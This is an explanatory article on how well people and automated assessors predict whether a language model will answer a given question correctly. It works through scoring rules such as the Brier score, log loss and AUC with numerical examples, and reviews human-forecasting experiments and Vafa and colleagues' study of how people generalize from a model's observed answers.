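# Human and Automated Predictions of Whether a Language Model Will Answer Correctly

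## What does it mean to predict whether a language model will succeed?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Some of its answers are wrong, often where users did not expect a mistake. Predicting whether it will succeed means estimating the chance that it will answer a given question correctly. People do this informally whenever they decide which tasks to give a chatbot and how much to trust its replies. Researchers have measured how accurate these informal guesses are and have built programs that make the same estimate. Both lines of work use items, which are questions or tasks whose answers someone can mark right or wrong.

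Here is a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test used to compare models. A store sells two products at $10 each. One costs the store $5.25 and the other $6.50. In what ratio should the store buy them to average a markup of 40% of the selling price? The average cost must be $6, so the store should buy two of the $5.25 product for every three of the $6.50 product. Will GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, pick the right ratio?

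A person can venture a number. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built an online game around this task: the player reads a question and enters a number between 0 and 1 for GPT-4's chance of getting it right, before seeing what GPT-4 wrote. The opening question asks for the capital of France. (The game concerns GPT-4 as it was at its launch, and Carlini warns players that newer models probably behave quite differently.)

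A separate program, called an assessor, can also supply the number. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical classifiers on a record of which MMLU-Pro questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, then used them to predict its success on new questions from their text. The best assessor gave GPT-4o a 0.968 probability of answering the markup question correctly, but GPT-4o got it wrong.

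The model can also predict its own success. Someone can ask it to state its chance of success in words, or can use the probabilities it computes while producing text as the prediction. In *RPRA* (2026), for instance, models had to predict, before answering, how a second model acting as judge would score them.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, proposes definitions for this subject and lists three possible predictors: people, the system itself, and an outside program called an assessor. Each relies on different evidence. A person has a sense of what is hard and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. An assessor has scores from earlier tests, sometimes for many models. A model has its own training but no information about how other models performed, and someone has to pay to run it before it produces an estimate. The paper also raises the concern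 that training a system both to answer well and to forecast its own failures may worsen its answers for the sake of better forecasts.

One miss is little evidence against a forecaster, whose forecasts can only be judged over many items. A forecast of 0.968 still implies about one failure in thirty. Pacchiardi and colleagues printed the markup question because it was an extreme case, with the highest forecast of any test item that GPT-4o failed. At the other extreme, the assessor gave 0.352 to a long legal question about a Detroit shopkeeper who carried his takings into Canada without reporting them, and GPT-4o answered it correctly.

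### Before the answer or after it, one item or a whole test

All of the forecasts above are made before the model answers, so they have to rest on what the forecaster knows about the model and the item. Someone who has seen the answer can judge it by checking the work or, if they cannot check it, by how convincing it looks. Suppose a model replies "three to two". Three products at $5.25 and two at $6.50 cost $28.75, or $5.75 apiece, which makes the markup 42.5%, so a reader can tell that the reply is wrong without knowing anything about the model.

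*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls these two approaches "anticipative" and "reactive." It grants that deciding is easier with the output in hand, but by then the user has paid for the run, and in some settings safety or privacy makes it unwise to produce the output at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues have another reason for barring assessors from using the answer. Training on human approval can make a model's output more persuasive, and an assessor that never sees the output is harder to fool. They do allow an assessor to use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a question.

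Predictions can also concern either a single item or a whole benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, and a model's overall share of correct answers on it is the base rate. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) defines correctness as a yes or no on one instance and performance as a property of a program on a whole task, which it treats as a distribution of instances. Someone can forecast performance well but correctness badly. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's average error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers use them to forecast the performance of models that do not exist yet, but they don't help predict whether a model will answer the markup question correctly. Anyone with a forecast for every item, however, can average them into a forecast for the whole benchmark.

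At either level, the task is to predict how replies will be marked, not how they will be worded. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) instead uses "unpredictability" to mean our inability to foresee which actions an intelligent system will take towards its goals.

### How to score a set of predictions

Suppose a model answers seven of ten items correctly, so its base rate is 0.7. A forecaster who knows only that rate does best to predict 0.7 for every item. A forecaster who thinks too highly of the model predicts 0.95 for every item. A forecaster with a rough idea of which items are hard predicts 0.9 for seven items, of which the model gets six right, and 0.3 for the other three, of which it gets one right. The forecaster in the last row of the table groups the items the same way but predicts probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

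| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every item | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for every item | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for seven items, 0.3 for three | 0.154 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 for the same seven, 0.01 for the same three | 0.196 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. For the 0.9/0.3 forecast, the six right items at 0.9 add 0.01 each, the wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, the right one at 0.3 adds 0.49, and the two wrong ones at 0.3 add 0.09 each. The total is 1.54, or 0.154 per item.

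The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times, a base rate of 30% compared with 70% in the example here. A constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". The modern version counts only one of them, which gives 0.21. The real forecaster in his table scored 0.19, or about 0.095 on the modern scale, which is a much larger improvement over the base rate than that of the 0.9/0.3 forecast in the example.

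The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome to reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7 but reports x, the expected score is 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², which is lowest when x is 0.7. (At x = 0.95 it is 0.2725, the table's second row.) If the gap were not squared, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4x, which keeps falling until x reaches 1, and the best policy would be to round every belief to 0 or 1. Brier also wanted to discourage this in 1950, when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

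Log loss is also proper. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome; Gneiting lists it as the "ignorance score". It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model gets an item right, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and a forecast of 0 has an infinite loss, which makes the average infinite too. In the last row of the table, the forecaster who pushed the numbers to 0.99 and 0.01 has a better Brier score than someone who says 0.7 throughout, but a far worse log loss. Two studies could therefore disagree about which predictor is better only because they used different scoring rules.

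Neither score separates errors of calibration from errors of discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecast is well calibrated, the model correctly answers 70% of the items given a probability of 0.7. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to items the model gets right than to items it gets wrong. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it for medical diagnosis as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here, each pair consists of one item the model got right and one it got wrong, and the ten items yield 21 such pairs. The 0.9/0.3 forecast gives the right item a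 higher probability in 12 pairs, the same probability in 8 and a lower one in 1. Ties count half, so the AUC is 16/21, or 0.76. A constant forecast ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

The table shows every combination of these faults. A forecast of 0.7 for every item is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone choose which items to hand over. A forecast of 0.95 for every item is overconfident and also fails to discriminate. The 0.9/0.3 forecast discriminates and is nearly calibrated, since the model answered 86% and 33% of the items in the two groups correctly, respectively. Changing the forecasts to 0.99 and 0.01 keeps the items in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.76, but the forecasts become too confident.

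Overconfidence and poor discrimination also have different remedies. A forecaster can correct overconfidence by moving predictions towards the base rate, which requires no new knowledge about any item. For example, lowering 0.95 to 0.7 improves the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21 and leaves the AUC unchanged. Similarly, one stored results page from Carlini's game states that the player's predictions were highly overconfident and that lower confidence would have improved the score with no change in accuracy. Improving discrimination requires some understanding of which items the model is likely to get wrong. Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Brier noted that agreement between forecasts and frequencies cannot show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones are near 0 and 1, and a cautious forecaster may rarely make such forecasts.

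### The best that any predictor could do

These measures grade a particular forecaster. A poor grade might be the forecaster's fault, or it might be that nobody could have done better, and it would be good to have a quantity that belongs more to the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes one. In its simple form, with the model and the user held fixed, it reads:

Q(F) = min over f in F of E[ S( f(i), v ) ]

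Here i is an item drawn from the user's requests, v is the mark the model's answer receives, f is a predictor that turns an item into a probability, and S is a proper score such as the Brier score. F is the class of predictors allowed, with limits on the data, computing power, memory or time they may use. Unpredictability Q is the lowest expected score that any predictor in F can reach. In the paper's example, a user named Alice sends requests to GPT-4, and neither retains memory between requests. Q measures how hard it is to predict GPT-4's successes on Alice's mix of requests, and a user with a different mix would get a different Q for the same model.

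How predictable a system is depends on the predictor. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's depend on fog, so a simple formula with one input predicts either system's failures well. Two others are affected by both conditions and need a formula with two inputs. No simple formula using these inputs works for the last two, though a more complex one might.

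Real data show a similar pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports results from a competition in which software agents had to reach rewards in a simulated arena. Burnell and colleagues forecast each success or failure in several ways. Always predicting the more common outcome with full certainty gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A model that also used features of the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, reached 0.148. The agents and their results were the same throughout, so the scores differed only because of what the forecaster knew and how the forecaster used it.

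An earlier paper, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), states the idea more generally. It defines a "predictive family" as the set of predictive models that an agent with limited resources may use, and measures the value of information by how much it improves prediction within that family. By the same logic, the rough sense of difficulty behind the 0.9/0.3 forecast improves the Brier score by 0.056, from 0.21 to 0.154. If a model always gives the same reply to the same question, a predictor with unlimited computing resources can simulate the model, grade the reply and never be wrong. How predictable a model is therefore depends on who is predicting and what resources they have.

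The other consequence is that even the best possible forecast has some expected error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares this to a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even a forecaster who knows the bias exactly can expect a Brier score no lower than 0.21 and a log loss no lower than 0.61.

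Those are the numbers in the first row of the table, and the coincidence is instructive. A forecaster who says 0.7 throughout and scores 0.21 may be facing ten coins, in which case no amount of study will help. Or the model may get seven of the items right on every run and the other three wrong on every run, and then somebody better informed could score zero. Most real cases should lie in between. If p is an item's own chance of success, the lowest Brier score that anyone can expect is the average of p(1 − p). Imagine six items that the model always gets right, two that it always gets wrong and two on which it is a toss-up. The expected number of right answers is still seven. The floor is now 0.05, and the remaining 0.16 of the base-rate score is open to anyone who can tell the items apart. (A lucky forecaster can dip below the floor on ten items, though not on average over many.)

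Repeated runs can show how much prediction error is unavoidable because a model's answers vary, and on at least some tests the amount seems to be small. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each at a low temperature, and 79.7% of the problems came out all passes or all failures. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that a problem's underlying success rate hardly changes between sessions, which supports treating p as a fixed property of an item for a given model and setting. In such conditions, most of an outsider's uncertainty about whether a model will succeed comes from not knowing enough about the items, rather than from randomness in the model's answers.

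### Why predictability alone is not enough

A model that fails every item has an unpredictability of zero, because the predictor only has to say 0 each time. A model that is always right is just as predictable. Between these extremes, a forecaster who always predicts the base rate q gets a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.029 for one that is right 97% of the time. The second score is lower only because the model is more accurate, not because the forecaster is more skilled, so Brier scores for models of different accuracy are not comparable without adjustment.

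Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use two measures that correct for the base rate, AUC and Winkler's score. AUC does not detect miscalibration, and it is undefined for a model that never succeeds, because there are no pairs of successes and failures to compare. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that always predicting the base rate scores 0, perfect prediction scores 1, and anything worse than the base rate scores below 0. On the ten items, the 0.9/0.3 forecast scores 0.26 and the constant 0.95 forecast scores −0.69.

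Neither correction shows whether the model is worth using. To assess that, Pacchiardi and colleagues score the model and its assessor as a pair. They withhold every item whose forecast falls below a threshold, measure the model's accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for each threshold. A user can then see what share of items the model can answer while its error rate stays under a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the model can answer seven of the ten items under the 0.9/0.3 forecast, and it gets one of them wrong. Under the constant forecasts it can answer none, because every item has the same forecast and the error rate on all ten is 30%. With a limit of 10%, it can answer none under the 0.9/0.3 forecast either.

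On this measure, a weaker model can score better than a stronger one. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an invented example in which one system has 66% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.132, and another has 50% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.029. They favour the weaker system at error limits of 1%, 5% and 10% because its assessor can predict where it will fail. The weaker model may well be the better choice for a user if a competent person can take over the items held back, but otherwise those items are left undone.

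## How well do people predict success before they see an answer?

To hold back the items a model would fail, people first have to guess which ones they are, and most users have only their own judgement to go on. Few researchers have measured how good that judgement is before any answer appears. Most of the experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Depending on the experiment, participants gave a probability for a single task, a score out of 12, or a yes or no, so the results don't provide a single figure for human forecasting skill.

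### Probabilities for single tasks

Players of Carlini's GPT-4 game estimated the probability that GPT-4 would complete each of 28 tasks correctly. The tasks start with naming the capital of France and include integrating by parts, solving crossword clues and a Wordle puzzle, finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, and drawing the US flag. The game scores each forecast by log loss, so a player who leaves every forecast at the default of 50% gets 0.69 on each task.

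A results page that Carlini's site stored for one player lists the average loss of all other players on each of the 28 tasks. The average is worse than 0.69 on every task except the capital of France (0.118) and the integration (0.558), and the mean of the 28 averages is about 1.40. A second player's results page gives nearly the same averages.

A forecaster who gives the actual outcome a 25% chance gets a log loss of 1.40. An average that high does not show that the typical player predicted GPT-4's success worse than someone who always says 50%. Log loss rises so steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0 that a minority of players can greatly raise the average. The largest loss on either page is 6.908, the penalty for giving the actual outcome a 0.1% chance. If 11% of the players made an error of that size on a task and everyone else said 50%, the average would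 be about 1.4.

Carlini's two stored players scored worse than the default for different reasons. One averaged 1.23, and three confident errors account for 60% of that player's total. Had the player said 50% on those three tasks, the average would have been 0.57, comfortably better than the default. The other player never put more than about 90% on the wrong outcome but still averaged 0.85, because on half of the tasks the player gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

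Other features of the game also make 1.40 a poor measure of how well people in general predict. Players were self-selected, and some may not have been serious. A loss of 0.118 on the capital of France corresponds to an 89% forecast, which is oddly low for such an easy question. Carlini also invites readers to submit questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4", and if the 28 tasks follow the same principle, they over-represent cases where intuition fails. A person who forecasts everyday requests well could score badly on such a list. It is also impossible to tell from the averages whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4. The game is good evidence that people can be confidently wrong about a model, but weak evidence of how often they are wrong on the questions they would normally ask.

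A paid experiment with more ordinary questions gives a better idea of what people base such forecasts on. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They asked 911 people for the chance that ChatGPT 3.5 would solve a given problem, and another 222 for the chance that a randomly chosen person would. Under the design registered in Raux (2023), *Human learning about AI performance*, participants also solved problems themselves and were paid for their forecasts by a "binarized scoring rule", in which a smaller squared error gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

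Dreyfuss and Raux measured a problem's human difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. For each extra percentage point of difficulty, participants' forecasts of success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Accurate forecasts for a randomly chosen person would by definition have fallen by one point, since a problem that 40% of people fail is solved by the other 60%. Accurate forecasts for ChatGPT 3.5 would have barely changed, because its successes were uncorrelated with human difficulty. It solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for the average person. Participants therefore gave difficulty too little weight when they forecast people and too much when they forecast ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for this habit of expecting problems that are hard for people to be hard for a model.

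Projection of this strength costs little in calibration. Take one problem that 10% of people fail and another that 60% fail. The forecasts for ChatGPT differ by 16 points although its chances are the same on both. If the two forecasts average out to the true rate of 82%, the error of 8 points either way adds only 0.0064 to a Brier score of 0.148. The harm lies in which problems people hand over. ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than people on the problems people find easy, so a user who delegates the easy ones and keeps the hard ones has the division of labour backwards. (Dreyfuss and Raux then revealed one result and asked again. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) also studies how people revise their beliefs after an observed answer.)

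### People expect more of an AI than of a person with the same record

Forecasts can also be too high or too low overall. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in January 2023 with 203 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the worker estimated their own score and the score of a partner who had faced the same questions. The partner was another person for some workers and an "AI system" for others. Workers never saw the partner's answers, and they earned a bonus of up to $2 for accurate estimates of the partner's score.

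The human partners were the five best and five worst performers from a pilot study. Kelly and colleagues then picked language models whose accuracy on each topic matched that of the human partners. The stronger partners, both human and model, got 9.3 out of 12 questions right (about 78%), and the weaker ones got 5.3 (about 44%).

A third of the workers received no feedback. On average, they expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves, a quarter of the whole set, and another person to score only 0.8 points higher. These workers knew nothing about their partner except whether it was an AI, so the 2.2-point gap measures how much more they expected of AI in general than of another person.

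The other workers saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Feedback removed most of the gap between their ratings of the AIs and of equally accurate people, but by the sixteenth set they still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points higher than its human equivalent and the weaker AI about 0.2 points higher. It corrected the workers' views of themselves less. Those with a weak partner ended up predicting similar scores for the partner and themselves, although the average worker scored about 3 points more.

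To find out what lay behind the estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a score by two hidden quantities, the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions:

expected score = f(ability − difficulty)

The function f turns ability minus difficulty into a score between 0 and 12, and a larger difference gives a higher score. A computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of many people on many sets. Kelly and colleagues fitted the same equation to the workers' guesses, which let them estimate from each worker's guesses about the AI how able that worker thought it was.

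On questions about cities, the stronger human partners got 71.3% right and the stronger AI got 70.8%. The fitted abilities imply that workers, who had received feedback throughout, put the human partner's chance of a correct answer 16 percentage points above their own and the AI's 27 points above their own.

The method can also test whether people judge a partner by their own sense of difficulty. For human partners, the best-fitting version kept the difficulties workers had perceived for themselves and shifted only the ability. For AI partners, a version with entirely separate difficulties fitted slightly better when workers had feedback and slightly worse when they had none. The differences are small, but workers who thought they had done badly on a set also marked down another person, while hardly marking down the AI. This fits with the weaker projection Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT.

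### One ability or several

Kelly and colleagues also asked whether people think an AI is better at some topics than others. A version of the model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the guesses better than a version with one general ability, so workers did distinguish between topics. But they expected an AI's abilities across topics to be highly correlated, much more so than a person's.

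Results for the weaker AI show how this expectation can make estimates less accurate. The AI correctly answered 62.5% of the mathematics questions and 52.1% of those on video games, but only 31.3% of those on cities and 29.2% of those on art. Workers began with similar estimates for art, video games and cities. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though those for mathematics and video games were already too low. After four rounds, their estimates still varied too little between topics.

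However, no single model had this record. Kelly and colleagues assembled the weaker AI from several models to match the human partners topic by topic. They used a small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, for art and cities, a larger version for video games, and a GPT-3 model for mathematics. Workers who expected the AI to be about equally good at everything were wrong about this combination, but might have been less wrong about a single model. The comparison with human partners still holds, because the human partners' records were nearly identical to the AI's and workers still expected more uniform ability from the AI.

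Workers in the experiment predicted the AI's score on a set of questions, a coarser prediction than in Carlini's game, so a worker could guess the score exactly without knowing which questions the AI had missed.

### The same success rate, but harder to predict

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, asked for a prediction on every attempt and compared an AI with a person on the same task. The AI was a neural network, not a language model, and had learned by trial and error to play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. Participants watched the first 50% to 75% of each landing before predicting the outcome, so their predictions also differ from forecasts made from the item alone.

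In June 2022, Kandul and colleagues had 119 students in Zurich play 30 rounds themselves and then predict, without feedback, the outcomes of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human operator. Students could earn 8 Swiss francs for a correct prediction on a landing drawn at random from each set of 20. The researchers had chosen recordings in which both pilots succeeded 60% of the time. Some students knew whether the AI or the human was flying, and others did not.

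| Share of correct predictions | AI's landings | Person's landings |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot known, successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Pilot known, failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Pilot known, all landings | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Pilot unknown, successful landings | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Pilot unknown, failed landings | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Pilot unknown, all landings | 58.2% | 65.8% |

The rows for all landings follow from the 60% success rate. In every row, students predicted the person's landings more accurately than the AI's, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Kandul and colleagues note that the students beat chance, which they set at 50%. But always predicting success would have been right on 60% of the landings, slightly more often than the students were about the AI. The students could still tell the AI's successful landings from its failed ones to some extent. For yes-or-no predictions, the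 AUC is the average of the shares correct on successes and on failures. It was 0.58 for the AI in both groups, and 0.68 and 0.66 for the person.

The gap was about as large when students did not know who was flying, so prejudice about machines cannot explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to how the AI flew. People usually steadied the craft above the middle of the landing area and then descended. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground to the centre, so a landing that was going well could look like a failure. The students had also just spent 30 rounds trying to land the craft themselves, which probably helped them judge another person's attempt.

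The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. When asked how many of their 20 guesses were right, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Students who landed more often in practice predicted no better, but they were more confident. Each additional 10 percentage points of landing success went with a rise of about 2 points in the share of guesses they believed correct. If this carries over to language models, people who are good at mathematics may be more confident in predicting whether a model will solve a mathematics problem, but no more accurate. It may not carry over, because the students could watch the spacecraft's behaviour unfold, whereas a user typing a question has not yet seen any of the model's answer.

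### Few forecasts of current models

These experiments used GPT-3 and its contemporaries, ChatGPT 3.5, and the launch version of GPT-4. Very few studies seem to ask people for item-by-item forecasts of models from 2025 or 2026, and the older results may not hold for these models. A current model would probably answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' trivia questions correctly, so their workers' high expectations would now be more accurate. Users have also now had years of practice with chatbots, unlike most of the workers in January 2023.

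Recent work also covers people's predictions of how models will compare with one another and how often they themselves will use AI. *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, the company Recall's account of its own forecasting event, reports that players expected GPT-5 to win about 72% of its comparisons with other models, but it won about 66%. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants expected to use AI help on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%, and the help did not measurably save them time or effort.

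*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question of projection. Participants predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. The problems had no right answers, so participants were predicting the model's behaviour rather than its success. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is GPT-4o's average choice, the average predictions fell between 0.08 and 0.20. Even the highest was four times as far from GPT-4o's average choice as from the average human choice.

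## What do people infer from the answers they have seen?

Most people who give a task to a language model have seen some of its earlier answers. They may trust it less on biology after it gets a chemistry question wrong, but a right answer about a television series probably won't change what they expect of it in arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question whose answer the person has not seen, and it gives the person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

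Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly (the prior belief). They then saw how a model had answered a different question and estimated the chance for the first question again (the posterior belief). The belief change is the posterior minus the prior. Someone who says 60%, sees the model fail a related question and then says 45% has a belief change of −15 percentage points. If the other question seems irrelevant, the belief stays at 60% and the change is zero.

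The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each worked through 15 pairs of questions about an unnamed, hypothetical model. The questions covered 79 tasks. Of these, 57 were subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice test that preceded MMLU-Pro, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because they were difficult for language models.

In a pilot with random pairs, most answers did not change anyone's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected their data in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth it rated most likely to do so. The seven stages produced 18,480 examples. For a test set, the researchers showed 492 more pairs to at least eight participants each and kept the majority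 response, bringing the total to 18,972 examples.

### Which answers change people's minds

On the test pairs, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the observed answer was right reached 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64.

These figures measure how well a machine predicts people's reactions, not a language model's behavior. An AUC of 0.81 means that people's reactions are fairly predictable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

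The AUC of 0.81 probably also overstates how predictable people's reactions are. Vafa and colleagues drew two thirds of the test set from the 1% of pairs that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. Ordinary pairs, which BERT rates less extremely, would be harder to tell apart. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't establish the paper's cautious suggestion that larger models are worse at predicting how people react, because BERT trained on thousands of examples while GPT-4 had ten in its prompt. The researchers also estimated GPT-4's probabilities from five sampled answers, which allows only six different values, and the resulting ties pull its AUC towards 0.5.

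People changed their beliefs more often after seeing a model answer wrongly than after seeing it answer correctly. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on a sample rich in changes, but the survey responses show the same difference. Difficulty seemed to matter too. BERT predicted that people would rarely change their beliefs about a model's performance on a complex chemistry question after seeing it answer a basic question about colour correctly, but would be more likely to if it got the colour question wrong. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

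Such inferences can be badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about saving and consumption became more confident that the model could do a line of arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, got that arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballer was playing where in one puzzle but not in another with nearly the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues tested on a small scale whether people make as many mistakes when they generalize about one another as when they generalize about language models. They used 585 pairs of questions from school chemistry and a type of logic puzzle. The researchers sorted participants' revised beliefs into three groups (below 30%, 30% to 70%, and above 70%) and looked at how often the answer was right in each. When the answers came from people, higher belief went with higher accuracy. For language models the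 relationship was less clear. Prejudice about AI cannot explain the difference, because participants knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. Kandul and colleagues likewise left the pilots in their experiment unidentified. However, the human answers came from only 15 people, and the test covered only two tasks.

### Do better models do worse when errors are costly?

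The paper is best known for its claim that, where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. In its example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After seeing a few answers, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of the answers wrong.

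The better model has the lower average, although it has answered twice as many kinds of question correctly. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong third of the answers does. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever the stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, the stronger fails at least one question, and the weaker answers at least one correctly. In their proof, the user gives the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

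To estimate that, they put 500 random pairs of questions to eight models. They had no participants' beliefs about most of these pairs, so they simulated them. BERT predicts whether a belief changes, not by how much, and the researchers filled in the size from the average beliefs that participants had reported after right and wrong answers. Each simulated belief then received a score:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

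Here y is 1 if the model answered the second question correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the simulated belief, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The score is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong. Each α corresponds to a confidence threshold of α/(1 + α) for relying on the model, so an α of 1 fits a user who relies on it above 50% confidence and an α of 99 fits one who requires 99%. Dividing the average score by its maximum puts it between 0 and 1. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

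| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.499 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. At 99%, it is 0.013 behind Alpaca 7B, a small model that Stanford researchers released in 2023.

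At high weights the score measures something narrower than success in use. Let q be the model's accuracy, b₁ the average belief on questions it gets right, and b₀ the average belief on questions it gets wrong. The normalized score is then

[q·b₁ + α(1 − q)(1 − b₀)] / [q + α(1 − q)]

When α is 99, the terms for wrong answers far outweigh the others, so the score is nearly 1 − b₀, the average disbelief on questions that the model got wrong. In the last row, simulated users were therefore about 62% or 63% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61% in Alpaca's.

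Dividing by the maximum also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it gives fewer wrong answers. Its accuracy on these questions can be calculated from the table only after correcting the thresholds, which appear to be mislabelled. If all rows use the same pairs, the formula limits a model's fall from the first row to the last to 9.8 times its fall from the 90% row to the last. Alpaca's is nearly 15 times as large, and five other models also exceed the limit. The numbers do fit the thresholds in the paper's appendix, which are 50%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Those thresholds imply that GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly and Llama-2 70B about 56%.

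Out of 100 random questions, GPT-4 would get about 25 wrong and Llama-2 70B about 44. If users rely on a model in proportion to their belief, as assumed in the score, they would accept about 16 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 27 from Llama-2 70B. GPT-4 would therefore do less harm, however much harm each error did. In the same reconstruction, the average belief in GPT-4 is about 63% both on the questions it answered correctly and on those it missed. So the simulated users could barely tell which questions GPT-4 would get right, and they were too pessimistic about it overall.

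The small gap may still be real, since the eight models rank almost by ability at the 99% threshold, but its cause is ordinary. A better model more often answers the observed question correctly, and a correct answer raises the belief that the model will get the next question right, even when it won't. A sensible user would react the same way. Sampling error could also account for a gap of this size between two models. If simulated beliefs vary by 15 points from pair to pair, an average over GPT-4's roughly 125 wrong answers has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Asking every model the same questions removes part of that error, but the paper's table doesn't include standard errors, so readers can't tell how much.

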